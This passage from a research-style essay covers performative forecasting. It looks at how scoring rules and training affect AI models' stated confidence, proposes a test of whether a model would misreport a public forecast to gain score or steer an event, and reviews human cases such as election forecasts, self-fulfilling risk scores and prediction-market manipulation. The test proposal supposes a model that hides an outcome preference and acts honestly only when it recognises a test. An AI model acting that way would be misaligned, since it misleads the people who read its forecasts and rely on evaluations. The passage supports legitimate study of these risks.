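Even when a reward gives no incentive to fail, its shape can affect the confidence a model states. Tan and colleagues compared several strictly proper rewards that penalise overconfidence and underconfidence differently. Under one of them, a model with a 70% chance of being right loses almost three times as much by claiming 90% as by claiming 50%. Models trained on rewards that penalised overconfidence more heavily tended to state lower confidence. An ideal forecaster would report the same number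 under all of these rewards, so the differences show that imperfect training can make a model's report depend on the reward, even if the model isn't trying to influence anything.

### Training on real events

Developers have also used these rewards to train models to forecast news. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) generated about 50,000 questions from news articles, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by a certain date. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give an answer and a probability. On 302 questions about later events, it had a better Brier score than a model 15 times its size.

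They first tried what they call a Brier-only reward, but it includes the correctness bonus, which makes it identical to Damani and colleagues' combined reward. Attempting an answer and reporting honest confidence should therefore always earn a higher expected reward than giving up. The model still answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time, with almost no confidence. When the researchers added another point for correctness, that rate fell to about 4%.

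The likely reason is that q² is very small when q is small. If the model has a 10% chance of being right, trying raises its expected reward by only 0.01 over answering "Unknown", which may be too little to affect training. With the extra point, the gain is 0.11. The proof guarantees that an honest attempt has the highest expected reward, but not that training will teach the model to make one.

Later projects use similar rewards. *AlphaBet* (2026) trains agents to update their forecasts over several dates, mainly with the Brier loss, and proves that any agent with the highest possible training reward also forecasts as well as possible. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) lets agents replay past events without seeing the outcomes. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that a 14-billion-parameter model trained with proper scores was as accurate as larger models and better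 calibrated.

*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that models trained on outcomes for too long may drift towards forecasts near 0% or 100%. The events used in training have already happened, so training can't reward a model for making them more predictable, and the drift must have another cause.

*FutureWorld* (2026) instead trains agents on live questions and rewards them with the negative Brier loss once the outcomes are known. If people acted on the forecasts before then, training could in principle reward agents for influencing the outcomes. But the training method compares several forecasts of the same event, all scored against the same outcome.

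In the running example, publishing a forecast of p makes the event's probability 0.42 + 0.3p. Suppose the model samples forecasts of 0.60 and 0.61, and someone publishes 0.61. The event's probability rises to 0.603, which improves the expected scores of both forecasts. But 0.60 is closer to that probability, so it scores better than 0.61, and training favours it. As in Hudson's zero-sum competition, a forecast gains no advantage over its rivals by making the event they all predict more predictable.

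Damani and colleagues' experiment differs because each response has its own outcome, which is whether its answer is correct. A response can then score better than other responses by making its own success or failure more predictable. Influence could also matter in live training if developers kept the version of a model with the best record, which is one reason Bengio and colleagues rule out that kind of selection.

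Treating forecasts as actions needn't change what a model learns. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) discusses a method in which a model samples an answer according to its own probabilities. The reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the probability the model gave that answer. On average, the updates point in the same direction as those from training the probabilities directly to minimise the Brier loss, but are half as large.

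### Telling a model that its forecast matters

When researchers change a reward and retrain, they get a different model, so the experiment shows what training selects for but not whether a finished model would change its report to get a better score or outcome. Good behaviour when predicting past events doesn't show this either. In a comment on *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson doubts that training in which predictions have no effect can ensure good behaviour when they do have an effect.

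A more direct test would tell a finished model that its forecast will affect an event, and see whether the forecast changes. No published experiment seems to have done this. The closest may be *Reflexivity as Prompt* (2026), which told language models how beliefs and prices can reinforce each other in financial markets. This explanation improved predictions of market direction fairly broadly for Google's Gemini, but only with a longer price history for OpenAI's GPT-5. Anthropic's Claude showed small and inconsistent gains. The explanation covered feedback among investors, not the effects of the models' own forecasts.

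*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) studied how people respond when an AI system predicts their choices. Participants repeatedly chose whether to take one box or two after the system had made its prediction. When it always predicted two boxes, its accuracy rose over five rounds because people adapted by taking two boxes more often. The system never updated its predictions, so the rise in accuracy is not evidence that it was trying to influence anyone.

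A test of the model itself could use the reaction function f(p) = 0.05 + 0.9p, which gives the event's probability after a public forecast of p. If the forecast is public, the only correct report is 0.5, but reports of 0 and 1 tie for the highest expected score under the Brier rule. In a control version, the forecast stays sealed until after the event, whose probability is 0.5 whatever the model reports. A model that reports 0.5 when the forecast is sealed and 0 or 1 when it is public is behaving as if it were optimizing its score.

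But it might have read the description of the scoring rule as a request to maximise the score, so the experimenter should also try the test without mentioning a score. A model that reports 0.5 both times may be honest, or it may not have noticed that 0 or 1 would score better. Asking it separately which reports have the highest expected score would show whether it could have worked this out.

To test for an outcome preference, the experimenter could also vary whether the event is welcome. The sealed version is important here because Cho and Koshiyama found that models can be optimistic or pessimistic even when their answers affect nothing. The researchers attribute the direction of this bias to how each developer trains its models after pretraining. If the bias stays the same when the forecast becomes public, it isn't evidence that the model is trying to change the event.

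A model that recognises the test could report honestly there and behave differently elsewhere. It could also conceal an outcome preference without meaning to deceive, because it doubts that the event is real. Consider the earlier forecaster with k = 1, who strongly wants to prevent an event whose probability is 0.42 + 0.3p. If she believes the event is real, she reports 0.30. If she thinks there is a 90% chance that the experimenter invented it, but still wants a good score, her dislike of the event counts only a tenth as much, and she reports about 0.64. The test would then barely reveal a preference that would lower her report by more than 30 percentage points in real use.

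A shift in the report is therefore more informative than the absence of one, although a model that shifts its report may only be treating the question as a puzzle about scores. Experimenters could make the influence real by having the model forecast what volunteers will do and showing them the forecasts. To avoid hurting anyone, they would have to choose unimportant events, such as which box a volunteer opens, so the experiment could miss preferences the model has about more serious events, such as a bank failure.

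## Records of public forecasts that changed events

A forecaster who wants a high score can gain by misreporting only if her readers react to the forecast. Under the Brier rule, her error is at most half the steepest slope of the reaction function, so we need to know how steep that function is in practice. Researchers have studied this most directly for elections.

### Election forecasts and turnout

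A forecast that one candidate will probably win may convince people that their votes don't matter. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) reports two experiments that tested this. In the first, 4,151 Americans read about an imaginary Senate race. Those who read that their preferred candidate would get 55% of the vote expected her to get 56.5% on average. Those who read the same polls summarised as an 87% chance of winning expected her to get 64.6% of the vote.

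In the second experiment, 1,171 people played five rounds of a voting game. Each player joined one of two teams and could pay $1 to vote, which raised the team's chance of winning. Each player gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. Before deciding, players saw randomly chosen forecasts of their team's vote share and its chance of winning. Voting fell by 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 5.1) when the forecast chance of winning was 20 points away from 50%, and by 6.9 points (3.6 to 10.2) when it was 40 points away. The forecast vote share had no detectable effect on voting.

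The evidence from real elections is mixed. Westwood and colleagues cite a study of French overseas territories in which turnout was 12 points lower when people voted after the release of exit polls. But exit polls leave little doubt about the result, so ordinary forecasts probably have a smaller effect. *One in a Million* (Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues, 2017) reports field experiments on whether voters respond to how close they think a race is. Westwood and colleagues list it among the studies in which postcards about a close race had no detectable effect on turnout, though nobody knows how many recipients read the postcards. A telephone experiment did find an effect among the people it reached.

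Other reassuring messages can also lower turnout. Cao and Athey (2024), in *Voter Confidence and Electoral Participation*, report a field experiment with 14,000 voters before the 2022 US midterms. Telling people about bipartisan oversight of elections raised their trust by 5 points but lowered turnout by 1.4 points.

These studies measure turnout, but the limit on a forecaster's error depends on how much her report changes the candidate's chance of winning. We can roughly convert one to the other for a nearly tied race in which 60% of people would otherwise vote. In the game, each 10 points away from even odds lowered voting by 1.7 points. If only the leader's supporters reacted this way, the leader would lose about 0.7 points of the vote. That would lower the leader's chance of winning by about 6 points if the race were as uncertain as the imaginary Senate race. The slope would be about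 −0.6, and a score-maximising forecaster could be off by as much as 30 points.

If both candidates' supporters reacted equally, the slope would be zero however far turnout fell. If the leader's supporters reacted a tenth more strongly than her rival's, the slope would be about −0.06, and the largest possible error would be 3 points. In the game, Westwood and colleagues found no evidence that forecasts of winning and forecasts of losing had different effects. They suspect that forecasts hurt Hillary Clinton in 2016 because the websites that published them had mostly left-leaning audiences. She lost Michigan by 0.2 points, so a drop in turnout of about a quarter of a point among her supporters alone could have made her lose the state. The slope depends on the difference between the two sides' reactions, which nobody has measured.

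### Risk scores that make themselves look accurate

Doctors sometimes use a patient's predicted outcome to decide whether to treat her. For example, a prognostic score for small-cell lung cancer helps them avoid burdensome treatment they expect to be futile. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows how such a policy can harm patients while the predictions seem to improve.

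In their hypothetical example, a hospital gives palliative radiotherapy to all its end-stage cancer patients and wants to treat fewer of them. It builds a model to predict six-month survival and stops treating patients with a poor prognosis, who have fast-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has stopped treating the patients who benefit most. The table illustrates this with invented numbers, assuming that half of the patients have fast-growing tumours.

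| | Hospital treats everyone | Hospital follows the model |
|---|---|---|
| Survival with slow-growing tumours | 70% | 70% |
| Survival with fast-growing tumours | 50% | 30% |
| Overall survival | 60% | 50% |
| Discrimination | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Discrimination is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen survivor a better prognosis than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. It rises here because the hospital has made the two groups more different. But acting on predictions can also make a useful model seem to get worse, as when doctors give an effective drug to patients with a high predicted risk of a heart attack and fewer of them have one.

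A calibration check would reveal a change, because the model predicts 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 30% now survive. The usual advice is to update the model on new data. The updated model would correctly predict 30%, and the hospital would keep withholding the treatment that would have raised survival to 50%. The model would have reached a harmful fixed point without anyone choosing the number for its effect.

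van Amsterdam and colleagues support their argument with proofs and simulations, including some with ordinary treatment effects. Their results show that standard checks can miss this kind of harm, but not how many patients it has affected.

### Markets, epidemics and banks

A forecasting error can work like an accidental experiment. On election night in 2018, the website FiveThirtyEight misread partial vote counts, and its live forecast briefly gave Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House of Representatives. Westwood and colleagues report that the odds on the betting market PredictIt rose above 50% and that US government bond yields rose by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. Financial experts attributed the rise in yields to fears of higher inflation under a Republican House. But traders could see the same partial counts, so the forecast may not have caused the whole movement. It also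 affected expectations of inflation rather than inflation itself.

Even accidents of this kind are rare in epidemics. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, point out that different Ebola forecasts may provoke different responses, so the forecast that minimises deaths may not be the most accurate. But if a forecaster predicts a large outbreak and few people fall ill, she may have prompted a successful response or she may have been wrong. Governments also react to the case counts behind her forecast, and might have acted without it.

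If an analyst warns of a bank run and one follows, her warning may have caused it, or she may have noticed a weakness that depositors were about to discover. To measure the effect of her warning, we would need to compare similar banks whose forecasts differed for reasons unrelated to the banks' financial health.

### Traders who can influence the event

Prediction markets record every trade, so their records can show what someone stood to gain when she acted or spoke. *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes traders who have confidential information about an event from those who can influence it. A Google engineer, for example, was accused of using internal data to bet on the company's search rankings. The former US congressman George Santos could influence the event he bet on, which was his own attendance at the 2026 State of the Union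 address.

Akin Gump's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading* (2026) describes what the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator, found. Santos bought "Yes" contracts on his attending a speech, which were traded on the exchange Kalshi, then asked his followers on X which suit he should wear to it. The price rose and he sold. The next day he complained about his journey and the price fell. He then posted a video insisting that he would attend, and the price rose again. About 40 minutes later, he began buying "No" contracts. On the day of the speech he posted that he was watching from an airport, and sold those contracts at a profit.

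In July 2026, the CFTC settled its first case alleging manipulation of a prediction market, with Santos. He agreed to give up about $17,500 in profits, pay an equal penalty and stop trading on regulated exchanges for three years. Kalshi fined him another $71,356 and banned him permanently (*Notice of Settlement of Disciplinary Action*, 2026). The exchange found that he made statements to move the price, some of them false or misleading, but did not find that he missed the speech to win his bet.

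Kalshi doesn't have to prove such a motive, because its rules ban anyone with any influence over an event from trading on it. Under this rule, it fined a candidate for governor of California and suspended him for five years for trading on his own candidacy. ABC News' *Prediction market Kalshi suspends 3 congressional candidates* (2026) reports similar suspensions for candidates who bet on their own races. A candidate who bets on herself has one more reason to win, but the bet doesn't show that she campaigned differently.

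Other traders may have tried to change how an exchange recorded an event. Weather is the usual example of something a forecaster can't influence, but on 15 April 2026 a sensor at Charles de Gaulle Airport in Paris recorded a sudden rise in temperature that no other station in the area detected. According to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026), someone had bet $119 on a high temperature on the exchange Polymarket and made a profit of $21,398. Police were still investigating that month, and online commentators suggested that someone had heated the sensor with a hairdryer or a lighter. Polymarket switched to a sensor at another airport. If someone did heat the sensor, McCarthy's assumption failed because the payment depended on a thermometer that a bettor could reach.

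In March 2026 bettors threatened to kill the military correspondent Emanuel Fabian over his report that an Iranian missile had struck open ground in Israel, as he describes in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket* (2026). In an interview carried by KWIT (2026), he said that people who had bet against a strike wanted him to attribute the impact to fragments of an intercepted missile, which wouldn't have counted, and he refused. According to NDTV's *Israeli Journalist Gets Death Threats After Reporting Missile Strike*, Polymarket said it had banned the accounts involved and would pass their details to the authorities.

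Penalties deter such conduct only if exchanges can detect it. Trading bans aside, someone facing only the CFTC's penalties against Santos could expect to profit if the chance of getting caught was below one half. Adding Kalshi's fine lowers that threshold to about one sixth. Brattle's *The Challenges of Detecting Event Contract Manipulation* (2026) argues against relying on losing traders to report suspicious events, because many will wrongly claim the event was rigged.

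### Scores and prizes on forecasting platforms

Forecasters with no money at stake may still misreport their probabilities if a platform's scoring method is flawed. Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, but Sempere and Lawsen showed in 2021 that its way of averaging the score over time made it improper. Each day's weight depended on how long the question actually stayed open. For a question planned to last a year, the first two weeks made up the whole score if the question closed then, but only 2/52 of it if the question stayed open all year.

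Suppose there is a 10% chance that a prime minister will resign two weeks from now, and otherwise he will stay all year. A forecaster who reports p for the first two weeks and 0 afterwards has an expected loss of

0.1(1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52)p².

This is lowest at about p = 0.74, so the site rewarded her for reporting 74% when she believed 10%. Weighting each day by the question's planned length makes the rule proper again. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the problem and that the private platform for its best forecasters used a proper rule.

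Prizes can also reward misreporting. If only the top few forecasters win, an unusual forecast that turns out well helps more than one that matches everybody else's. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a tournament with five questions and 30 rivals. A forecaster who knew the true probabilities finished in the top three 13.5% of the time if she reported them honestly, and 17.3% of the time if she misreported on two questions. With more questions, the benefit of misreporting on any one of them shrank.

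### Why a forecaster picked her number

A forecaster may change an event without knowing it. She may also know that her forecast will affect people and still publish what she believes. An election forecaster who has read Westwood and colleagues has reason to expect a confident forecast to lower turnout, but she won't necessarily adjust her numbers to prevent that.

Observational data can show that a forecast had an effect if the forecast varied for reasons unrelated to the event, as in the 2018 error. Messages and other documents can show that a forecaster expected the effect. It is much harder to show that she chose the number because of that effect, since we need to know what she would have reported if the effect had been different.

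Even when forecasters misreport in a way that fits their incentives, they may not be doing so deliberately. On Good Judgment Open, early forecasts gave too high a probability that Thailand's prime minister would leave office, as the flawed scoring rule encouraged. Sempere and Lawsen doubt that forecasters did this consciously. Forecasters may have learned to do it from their scores, or those who happened to forecast this way may have risen in the rankings, much as selection favoured some of Krueger and colleagues' predictors.

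Better evidence comes from an admission by a leading forecaster on the platform CSET-Foretell. He commented that he would earn many points if the US government sued a large technology company, and that if it didn't, he would find out only years later, when he "wouldn't care". Sempere and Lawsen conclude that he had stopped reporting his true probabilities. His comment suggests that he wanted points he could enjoy soon, not that he wanted a lawsuit.

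Without an admission, motives often remain disputed. In 2017 an obscure group called Delphi Analytica published a poll showing the musician Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow. The price of a PredictIt contract on her re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 before recovering to 70. A political scientist who investigated thought the group mainly wanted to fool the press and perhaps also to move the market, but the group denied that its purpose was to move markets. K&L Gates' *2026 Mid Year Prediction Market Report* (2026) raises a related concern that political actors may trade to influence public perceptions instead of for profit. Observers can't tell from the price alone whether a trader is doing this or sincerely disagrees with the market.

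A forecaster's accuracy is also weak evidence of whether she chose her reports to influence events. Suppose she believes that candidates of a certain kind have an 80% chance of winning, but always reports 77% to encourage their supporters to vote. Even if her beliefs were perfectly calibrated, we would need about 1,400 independent elections to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

The forecaster's private notes would help, but a public forecast lower than her private one wouldn't prove that she was trying to raise turnout. If she expected a confident forecast to keep the candidate's supporters at home, an honest public forecast would also be lower, because publishing it would reduce the candidate's chance of winning. We would need to know how large an effect she expected before we could tell whether she had adjusted her forecast for the reaction or chosen it to change the result.
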